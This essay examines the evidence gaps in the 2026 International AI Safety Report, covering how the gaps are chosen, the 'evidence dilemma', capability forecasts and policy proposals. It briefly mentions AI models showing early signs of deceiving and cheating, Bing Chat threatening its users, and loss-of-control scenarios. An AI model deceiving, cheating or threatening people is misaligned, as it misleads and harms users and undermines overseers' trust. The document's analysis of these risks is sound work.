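# Research gaps and open questions in the International AI Safety Report

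## The report series and what it counts as a gap

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of scientific research on general-purpose AI, or AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what such AI can do, what harm it could cause, and how far existing precautions reduce that harm. Governments asked for the report in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, which came out in February 2026.

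Much of that edition concerns what researchers do not know, and its sections contain passages headed "Evidence gaps" that describe what is missing. Companies could publish some of the missing facts now, but finding others would require a kind of test that nobody has invented. Policymakers have to either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence while harm may occur, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma".

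### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The mandate dates from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to a statement by the summit's chair, the countries present agreed to support an international, independent and inclusive report on "frontier AI", the most capable systems of the day, and Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it (UK government, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, told the delegates that the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

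In a press release issued the same day, the UK government (2023) asked Bengio to assess existing research and "set out the priority areas for further research", so listing the gaps was part of the commission from the start.

Five texts have followed.

| Date | Text | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* | AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 |
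| 29 January 2025 | First full edition | AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | Capabilities and risk implications |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition | AI Impact Summit, India, February 2026 |

The interim report and both full editions each came out shortly before an international summit, so their deadlines depend on the summit schedule. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* quotes Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, who expected the interim report to inform the talks in Seoul. The Key Updates were introduced because the field moves too fast for one report a year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* on the day the first update appeared.

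Nothing further in the series appears to have come out between February and early October 2026. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page revised on 1 June 2026, still lists two Key Updates. Two newer documents by other bodies are easy to confuse with the series. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, and its press release describes much the same problem, that evidence arrives too late to act on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in August and draws research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities.

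### What the writers undertake to do

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues synthesize evidence that appeared before December 2025. They add forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios for 2030 developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the chapter on risks, they warn that including a risk does not mean that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action.

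The International AI Safety Report makes no "specific policy recommendations", but it does make general statements that lean towards action without specifying which laws governments should pass. In the section on future capabilities, it calls planning for several scenarios essential. In the section on AI-generated fakes, under the heading "Evidence gaps", it says there is a need for several ways of detecting or reporting incidents.

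The International AI Safety Report identifies gaps "to guide future research" where uncertainty is high. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is thinnest there. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition covered. The number of gaps in the 2026 edition therefore partly reflects its choice of subject and is not a measure of how little anyone knows about AI in general.

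### How a section is built

Most sections present, in order, key information, findings, updates since the previous edition, evidence gaps, mitigations, and challenges for policymakers. Section 1.1 briefly explains how developers make general-purpose AI and introduces most of the terms needed to understand the gaps.

It opens with a box of key information in four bullet points. One is that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

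A model is a trained network of simple processing units and the numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly the units affect one another. A system is one or more models plus the parts that turn them into a product, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses models such as GPT-5.

Developers train a model in two main stages. During pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it on a smaller dataset from one field or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. They compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also add safeguards, technical measures against harmful behaviour or misuse,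 such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Some developers keep a released model's weights private and offer access over the internet. Others publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify.

Under "updates", Bengio and colleagues report what changed during 2025. One item is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Another is the spread of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface.

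The evidence gaps come next, in a single paragraph at the end of nine pages. The writers say that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and know least about the systems that companies use only in-house. They acknowledge that secrecy sometimes protects legitimate trade secrets, but add that it makes independent study harder.

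Section 1.1 has no parts on mitigations or challenges for policymakers. Neither does section 1.2, on current capabilities, although the introduction lists challenges for policymakers as part of every section. The full template appears in sections on risks, such as 2.1.1 on AI-generated content and crime. The mitigations part of 2.1.1 includes a study in which warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most were still fooled. The first challenge the section lists for policymakers is unreliable statistics.

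Those unreliable statistics are also the section's main evidence gap, and they appear in the executive summary, the box of key information, the opening paragraph and the discussion of fraud as well. Some gaps appear only outside the "Evidence gaps" heading. Section 1.1, for example, gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and notes in parentheses that the cost of its pre-training was not reported. Collecting only the passages under the heading would miss remarks like this, so it makes more sense to count any statement that something is unknown or unmeasured as a gap, wherever it appears.

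### Four kinds of gap

The four kinds of gap below are an outside interpretation of the International AI Safety Report, which does not sort its gaps by kind. The division is useful because what would close a gap, and who would have to do it, depends on why the evidence is missing.

Some figures are missing because nobody collects them systematically. The clearest case, in Section 2.1.1, is the frequency and severity of harm from AI-generated fakes. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This figure doesn't show a trend or how badly the victims were harmed, and some victims may not know that the images exist. Most of the other evidence comes from incident databases. The OECD's database shows a marked rise in monthly incidents involving AI-generated content since 2021, which could mean more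 abuse, more reporting, or both. Fraud victims and institutions often keep quiet out of embarrassment. No scientific obstacle prevents a government from running a large annual survey, but it would need funding and candid answers.

Other gaps concern information that exists but that its holders do not share. Almost all the gaps listed in the single paragraph on gaps in section 1.1 are of this kind. Developers know how they tested a model before release and which models their staff use internally, but outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish, which varies a great deal between companies. Governments also withhold information. According to a box on biological and chemical weapons, much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on states' use of AI. More research by outsiders would do little to close these gaps, so the stated aim of guiding future research fits them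 poorly. They close when a company or government decides to disclose the information or is legally required to.

A harder case is a quantity that no existing method can measure. One important example, from Section 1.2, is that nobody can show with high confidence that an AI system is unable to do something dangerous. If a model fails on a hundred prompts about a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the prompts badly or given it the wrong tools. Models' ability to add large numbers, for example, jumped once researchers prompted them to work step by step. The section on cyberattacks mentions reports of third parties who built better software around certain models and drew out more hacking ability than pre-deployment tests had found. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing proves much less, and running more tests of the same type does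 not fix that.

The same limit affects forecasts. According to section 1.3, researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will acquire a given capability, and they do not understand well how benchmark scores relate to performance in real work. So even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would leave the practical consequences highly uncertain.

Finally, experts have evidence on some questions but disagree about what it means. Section 2.1.4, on biological and chemical risks, describes a debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly help existing experts or novices. The number of people able to build a weapon grows if AI lets novices do what only experts could do before, but stays roughly the same if it mostly makes experts more efficient. Those who worry about novices can point to a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory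 protocols. They can also point to an experiment in which people with an AI system that lacked the relevant safeguards did substantially better on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon than people with only the internet. Sceptics answer that a novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and skill at complex procedures. They can add that earlier experiments of the same type found little or no effect, although Bengio and colleagues note that those experiments were small and soon out of date.

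Better experiments could narrow that dispute, but they would not settle every dispute in the text. Researchers also disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and harmful manipulation begins, and part of that disagreement is over how to define manipulation. A study can measure how much a chatbot shifts people's opinions without establishing whether the shift was manipulation.

The four kinds of gap overlap, as data contamination shows. Contamination occurs when a model is trained on questions from a benchmark later used to test it, which inflates its score. According to the report, most developers neither track nor disclose it, so for some models the company may have unpublished records of it, and for others no records may exist.

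Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance, are another mixed case. Studies suggest a threefold improvement a year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Bengio and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to limited data on training methods and model design, some of which developers presumably hold. Over four years, a twofold yearly gain cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 16, and a sixfold gain cuts it by a factor of about 1,300. Yet Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the upper bound could bring a saving of 10 to 100 times by 2030, which is closer to what yearly gains of two or three times would produce. If the high estimate is right, far more organisations could afford to train a model of today's standard by 2030 than their figure implies.

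## How a gap gets into the report

Planning for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report began in February 2025, a year before publication. Section 1.1, for example, describes the secrecy of AI companies as a gap and cites eleven works in support. The report also lists the people and organisations that wrote or reviewed the text.

### From scope to final text

The scope is set first, and a gap can appear only if its subject is in the report. Bengio writes in his foreword that he and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks "following extensive consultation", but he doesn't say there whom they consulted. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the members of the government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". Company secrecy would fit almost any scope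 for a report on advanced AI, so the choice of scope was probably never likely to exclude this gap.

Under Bengio, 33 writers drafted the report: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. The contributor list does not match writers to sections, so an outsider cannot tell who decided that secrecy was the main gap in section 1.1.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. These were probably the 71 "informal reviewers" listed in the acknowledgements, who include the economist David Autor. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society.

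The 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the companies that withhold information could comment on the paragraph about secrecy. They can catch errors that nobody outside would notice, but they also have a reason to want gentler wording. Readers can't tell whether a company asked for the paragraph's concession about trade secrets or the writers would have included it anyway.

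Five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the report, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of its writers, so this group of reviewers is not fully external.

After the review, the writers and Bengio consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". Reviewers can therefore propose a gap or object to one, but they cannot add or delete gaps themselves.

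The writers made at least one exception to their December 2025 cut-off for evidence, citing a December paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 in a table of example systems. New research could have closed a gap described in the report during the about two months between the cut-off and publication.

The previous edition had a similar problem. After its writing period ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests. Bengio (2025) added a Chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, in which he called evidence on the safety implications an urgent priority for research. He had in effect added a research gap himself after the writing had finished. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists no such note.

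### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out formal procedures for the series. Under them, the Chair makes the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. Bengio and colleagues instead say that the writing team, led by the Chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The two accounts conflict only if Bengio, the Chair, disagrees with his writers about a passage, in which case the 2024 procedures give him the final decision.

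Those procedures may no longer apply. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the first full edition followed them, but they were written only for that edition and the interim report, and the government planned to update them before any further report. As of October 2025, the change log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page listed one change since February 2024, to the list of panel members.

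Under the procedures, the panel meets at least twice while each report is being written, with Bengio presiding. A secretariat shared by the UK AI Security Institute and Bengio's research institute, Mila, collates the comments and coordinates the edits. When members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for consensus. If they cannot find it, Bengio decides, and members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

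The interim report has a section headed "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions don't list one. Perhaps nobody disagreed strongly enough to ask for one, or any dissent went into footnotes. Either way, a reader cannot easily find out whether a government's nominee thought that a listed gap was unimportant or that a major one was missing.

### No published method for choosing gaps

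No edition appears to document how its writers decide what counts as a gap, or which gaps matter most. The 2024 procedures require writers to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and to explain where and why experts disagree, but include no rule for choosing which unknowns to include. Bengio in 2025 and Bengio and colleagues in 2026 describe the process without mentioning a survey of experts, a vote, a scoring system or a systematic search of the literature. In a systematic review, by contrast, the reviewers state which databases and search terms they used and how they selected studies, so that others can repeat the search and check the result.

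Gaps seem to be chosen by expert judgement instead, with other experts checking the result. The paragraph in section 1.1 opens with the "main evidence gaps", so somebody must have ranked them at least informally, but there is no stated criterion. It then lists areas in which "various researchers" have found too little transparency: training data, models, agents, evaluations, development pipelines and safety. Each has at least one citation, and the writer seems to know the literature and to have gathered complaints already in print.

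Expert judgement is a reasonable way to write a broad review in under a year, but gaps that no researcher has written about are harder to include because the writer has nothing to cite. The list also doesn't rank the gaps, so a funder could not tell from it whether to pay first for audits of training data or for studies of agents.

The report's template probably also prompts writers to list gaps. Bengio wrote that the contributors restructured the 2025 edition to be more relevant to policymakers, partly by highlighting evidence gaps. When a section has a slot for gaps, its writer will look for something to put there, whether the subject is well understood or barely studied. This is another reason not to treat the number of gaps as a measure of how little is known.

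### The one stated principle

Bengio and colleagues state only one principle of selection. They focus on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is "most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest". This principle applies to whole subjects and does not help to choose between individual gaps.

The argument also depends on the premise that the most advanced AI capabilities are the least understood. This is plausible for loss of control, scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Current systems lack the capabilities for that, so researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

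The premise is doubtful as a general rule. People can be ignorant of something simply because nobody has counted it, as with the number of victims of AI-generated fakes. Poor understanding also can't have been the only test for inclusion, because the edition covers some subjects on which the evidence is fairly good. The introduction lists harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as areas with robust empirical evidence, and AI-generated content and cyberattacks each have their own section.

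Two other reasons in the text explain the choice of subjects better. The Bletchley Declaration, which followed the 2023 summit, emphasised the safety risks of frontier AI, so the report's focus is close to its original mandate. A narrower report also leaves broader social questions to other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel.

In practice, the principle favours questions about what the most capable models might soon do, such as whether they could help a novice build a weapon, over questions about harms already familiar from older systems. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy violations, for example.

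It also does little for countries far from the frontier of AI development. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw links AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. Among the 33 writers, apparently only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in Beijing, works for an organisation based outside Europe and North America. The panel is much more international, with nominees from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but its members only advise, so a gap that matters mostly in those countries would have to enter the report through a reviewer's comment.

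Concentration of power is a borderline case. Vaishnaw mentions it among the wider impacts that the edition reviews, but it has no section of its own, whereas the 2025 edition had one on market concentration. Bengio told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that the media and the public give less attention than they should to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians. The same criticism applies to his own report's table of contents.

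### Who wrote the works behind one gap

Counting authors gives a rough idea of how far the contributors draw on their own research. For the claim that transparency is limited and inconsistent, Bengio and colleagues cite eight works in a row, references 104 to 111. Three of the eight have a 2026 writer or senior adviser among their authors:

- The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. Its authors include Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej, all of them 2026 writers.
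- A proposal for regular transparency reports, by the same three and others, including the senior adviser Arvind Narayanan.
- A proposal for "audit cards" that would put AI evaluations in context, co-written by Stephen Casper, another 2026 writer.

The total depends on who counts as a contributor. Counting informal reviewers raises it to four, because Tobin South co-wrote a paper on the origins of training data. Also counting writers of earlier editions raises it to five, because Shayne Longpre, who worked on the first two, led an audit of dataset licences. Of the other three works, two have no listed contributor as an author, and the reference for the third, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, names no individuals.

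The paragraph also draws on three other works. Casper led one, an index of AI agents. The other two are about AI systems that companies use only internally, and Charlotte Stix and Girish Sastry, who both wrote for the 2026 report, worked on one of those. On the strict count, current contributors helped produce five of the eleven works the gap is based on.

Section 1.1 cites 59 other works between its explanation of deep learning and the gap paragraph. At least nine have a current contributor as an author, and there may be more, because the reference list shortens long lists of authors. Four of the nine are well-known works on neural networks by Bengio or by Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, which any introduction might cite. So the section seems to cite the contributors' own work more heavily where it describes what is missing than where it describes the technology. Eleven works from one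 paragraph are far too few to show that the whole edition follows this pattern.

The innocent explanation is that the writers were chosen for their expertise. Few people measure how open AI companies are, and under the 2024 procedures the Chair is to recruit writers with a range of expertise. Leaving out the Foundation Model Transparency Index because its authors were on the team would have made the review worse.

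The other explanation is self-selection. Researchers often identify gaps that match the work they want funded next. Someone who has spent years scoring companies on disclosure is likely to see poor disclosure as the main problem, and benefits if funders agree.

Expertise explains this gap better than self-selection does, because at least two of the eight works come from people with no listed role in the series and support the same complaint. Self-selection is much harder to rule out for gaps that are missing from the report, because readers can't use a reference list to find a question that none of the contributors study.

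Clearer disclosure of when the report cites its own contributors would help. Bengio and colleagues already mark a cited work with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if most of its authors are affiliated with one. They have no equivalent mark for work by their own writers and advisers. The 2024 procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the contributor list gives only names, roles and affiliations, so a reader has to compare it with the bibliography by hand to find these works.

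### Independence and the missing American nominee

The British government commissioned the report, owns the copyright and supplies part of the secretariat, so a sceptic could suspect it of influencing which gaps appear. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the government had agreed to complete independence for the scientists. The government also described its hosting of the secretariat as an interim arrangement until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

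The report focuses on emerging risks because the evidence on them is thin, which leaves it open to attack from governments that think such risks are overblown. At the summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that AI policy centred on safety and speculative risks holds back competition and protects established companies, according to the French site Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle : les États-Unis ne veulent pas entendre parler d'une gouvernance mondiale* (2026). He was criticising international AI governance in general, and the quoted remarks do not mention the report, but the same complaint could easily be made against it. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this complaint in their executive summary, where they write that some emerging risks have already caused documented harm and that others could be severe.

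The United States had a nominee on the panel, Saif M. Khan of the Commerce Department, for both the interim report and the 2025 edition. The panel list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, updated on 4 July 2025, still includes an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating countries, down from 30 the year before, and the United States is not one of them.

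Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, and said wider consensus would be better. It is unclear whether the US objected to the text or was pulling back from international work on AI more generally.

The United States' departure from the panel changed little about who chose the gaps, because the panel only advises, and American researchers and companies still wrote and reviewed much of the text. It matters more for what happens to the gaps afterwards, because panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody now has that job in the United States. This is a particular problem for the gap about secrecy, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are all American, and the US government is best placed to make them disclose more.

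## The evidence dilemma

Waiting for researchers to close the gaps described so far is risky, according to the introduction of the International AI Safety Report, because general-purpose AI changes quickly while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. The executive summary describes the danger of acting early slightly differently, as the possibility that ineffective measures become entrenched.

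### Four premises

The evidence dilemma depends on four premises: AI capabilities change fast and unpredictably, evidence of harm arrives later, early action can lock in bad measures, and waiting can expose people to serious harm. If any of them is false, the dilemma mostly goes away. For example, if bad rules were easy to repeal, governments could regulate early and correct their mistakes.

The unpredictability of AI progress contributes more to the evidence dilemma than its speed does, because governments could legislate in advance for a technology that changed quickly along a known path. Unpredictability is also harder to establish, whereas speed is easy to document. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were new and their implications uncertain. By October, Bengio and colleagues wrote, millions of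 people were using them every day.

The lag in evidence varies widely between risks. Researchers have solid evidence that AI-generated fakes harm people, though nobody knows how many. For other risks, evidence has only begun to appear. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year. The article mentions early signs of AI models deceiving and cheating.

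The claim that bad measures become entrenched has the least support, and neither the executive summary nor the introduction gives an example. A plausible example is a law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, as some studies suggest, after three years a developer can match a given model with 1/27 of the computing power. The law would then miss models as capable as the ones it originally covered. How much that matters depends on how easily legislators can change the threshold.

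In the same interview, Bengio illustrated the danger of waiting with a cyberattack in late 2025, in which hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

### Collingridge's older dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

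The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's dilemma both involve making decisions without enough knowledge. Collingridge worried that the technology would become entrenched, which is a reason for governments to act early, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry that the policy will, which is a reason to hold back.

According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore learn what to do only after doing it has become difficult or impossible. The short statement of the evidence dilemma does not mention this risk.

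Collingridge expected people to keep being wrong about new technologies, so he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that people could easily reverse once they discovered a mistake. By that standard, a law on AI that expires after two years unless legislators renew it is better than a permanent law with the same text.

### How well can anyone forecast AI progress?

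Section 1.3 of the 2026 edition, on capabilities by 2030, is the best place to test whether AI progress is really unpredictable. Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident about the inputs to AI progress. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and they think shortages of chips or energy probably won't stop this growth before 2030.

The section's box of key information has training computing power growing 125-fold by 2030, while the main text has it growing about 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth gives 125 over three years and 3,125 over five, so the two figures probably count from different starting years.

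The capabilities developers will gain from all that computing power are much less certain. Individual capabilities are hard to predict, and the evidence gaps in section 1.3 also include whether data, energy, chips and capital will keep up with demand, and how far AI could speed up its own development by automating AI research. Bengio and colleagues find "minimal empirical understanding" of that last question.

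The International AI Safety Report illustrates the range of outcomes with four scenarios from the OECD, which are described in full in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The historical comparisons below also appear in the report.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but make things up and need a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
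| Progress slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots mostly still lag | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

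Hobbs and colleagues didn't assign probabilities to these scenarios. They concluded that the evidence up to October 2025 was too weak to rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. A government preparing for the first scenario would worry about unreliable chatbots, and one preparing for the last would worry about mass replacement of office workers.

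The OECD paper is not independent confirmation of the International AI Safety Report's view, because seven of the nine external experts it thanks by name are Bengio and six of his senior advisers. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers a partial comparison. In its five scenarios, progress slows, continues or takes off, but there is no separate group in which progress stops.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey on the chance of a sudden acceleration in AI progress, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting took part, along with ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions. They estimated the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period will bring as much progress as the six years from the start of 2018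 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among those with AI experience and 8% among the superforecasters.

METR measured "progress" by effective compute, which accounts for both larger training runs and better methods. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Six years of growth in effective compute may not feel like six years of improvement to someone who uses the product.

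The survey was also very small, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Just one of the eight AI forecasters had a doctorate in computer science. The 2026 edition calls the survey a pilot study, but section 1.3 doesn't mention how few people took part.

Knowing what would change the two percentages is more useful than the percentages themselves. METR asked the participants to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median then rose from 8% to 18%, while the AI forecasters' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have been weak evidence for either group, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. So the two groups mostly agree about which evidence would settle their disagreement over speed.

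AI forecasters and superforecasters disagree far more about consequences. METR also asked them about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 or a doubling of world energy consumption within a year. For every event, the AI forecasters' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Asking them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. Better forecasts of capabilities would therefore leave much of the dispute over AI policy unresolved.

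Progress since the 2026 edition went to press looks faster than the edition's central projection. Bengio and colleagues assumed that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's revised data for 2026 show that length growing about tenfold a year.

In 2025 the best agents could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the length of these tasks doubles every seven months, it will reach 50 hours, a little more than a working week, in almost four years. If it grows tenfold each year, it will get there in two. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers use a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs.

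Other evidence points to acceleration too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted different curves to past data on four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's task lengths are one of the three, so the two findings overlap.

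Some new evidence also bears on whether AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in a METR research note that this plausibly makes individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. His estimate relies on the company's account of its own work and on standard economic assumptions, and a faster researcher may still have to wait weeks for an experiment to finish.

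A stall beginning in 2025 now seems very unlikely, though one could still begin later. This doesn't make forecasts reliable, since even the seven-month trend, the most solid prediction in section 1.3, was in doubt within months.

### What the choice depends on

A small calculation shows which quantities matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from the International AI Safety Report.

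Suppose a measure against some AI risk costs C. With probability p, the risk is serious and does damage worth L if nobody checks it. If policymakers wait, a share s of that damage occurs before the evidence arrives, and they then pay C to prevent the rest.

Acting now costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the risk isn't real and sL + C if it is, so the expected cost of waiting is p(sL + C). Acting now is cheaper if

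s > (1 − p)C / (pL)

With p = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 5, the threshold is 0.45. If half of the damage comes before the evidence, the expected loss is 5 from acting and 0.1 × (50 + 5) = 5.5 from waiting, so acting is slightly better.

But policymakers could also pay for evidence to arrive sooner. Suppose spending 1 on research and monitoring cuts s from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected cost is then 1 + 0.1 × (20 + 5) = 3.5, which is lower than the expected cost of either acting or waiting.

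The result is very sensitive to p, the number people disagree about most. The survey's figures for extreme events show how much they disagree, although some of those events, such as a jump in energy use, aren't necessarily harmful. If p is 18%, acting early is better once s, the share of the damage that would come before the evidence, reaches 0.23. If p is 0.5%, s would have to reach about 10. Since s can't be more than 1, early action is never worth it in that case.

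Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should not choose the evidence option either, because its expected loss is about 1.1, compared with about 0.3 for waiting. With these figures, gathering evidence is worthwhile only for people who put the risk above roughly 3%. Doing more research first is therefore not a neutral compromise unless the research takes few resources.

The calculation also assumes that the early measure works. If it prevents only half of the damage and nobody can replace it, acting early costs 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10, almost twice as much as waiting. Collingridge's worry strengthens the case for acting early. If the same measure costs 20 once everybody depends on the technology, waiting costs 0.1 × (50 + 20) = 7.

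### Policy that produces evidence

In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argued for the third option in the journal *Science*. They start from the evidence dilemma but argue that it does not justify inaction by policymakers, because policy can itself help produce evidence faster.

Policy fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The choice of standard matters for AI because a government that demanded the equivalent of a clinical trial before acting on a new kind of risk might wait until the harm had happened.

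Several of their proposals would produce evidence sooner. Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, together with outside testers who disclose how much time and access they had and whether they were free to publish bad results. Companies should tell the public more about their safety practices, because journalists, academics and citizens often discover harms. After release, governments should monitor harms more closely, perhaps with something like the American database for cyber incidents.

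Bommasani et al. also want legal protection for independent researchers. To measure how easily somebody could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which most developers' terms of service prohibit. They risk losing their accounts or being sued for doing work that the public needs. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to carry out, because it mainly requires companies or legislators to remove restrictions on this research.

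The International AI Safety Report favours acting now where the evidence is already good. Insecure software and poorly controlled sales of biological materials are dangerous even without AI, so fixing them helps whether or not AI makes the threat worse. In the calculation above, the benefits of such fixes don't depend on p.

The proposals on testing, disclosure, monitoring and independent research work by producing evidence sooner, so they do little when the evidence arrives at the same time as the harm. Monitoring can reveal a slow rise in fraud while there is still time to respond, but there might be no convincing evidence that a catastrophic attack is possible until one happens.

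### Can demands for evidence be a way to delay?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to holding regulation to a high standard of evidence. They argue that insisting on this standard can make the evidence harder to get.

Their first reason is that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The evidence lag in this case came from Microsoft's decision not to publish, rather than from the pace of science. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a good safety record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

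Companies also have a legal reason to avoid learning about risks. Casper and colleagues cite lawyers who warn businesses that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could later help someone sue them. If no law requires developers to document risks, they may be legally safer writing nothing down.

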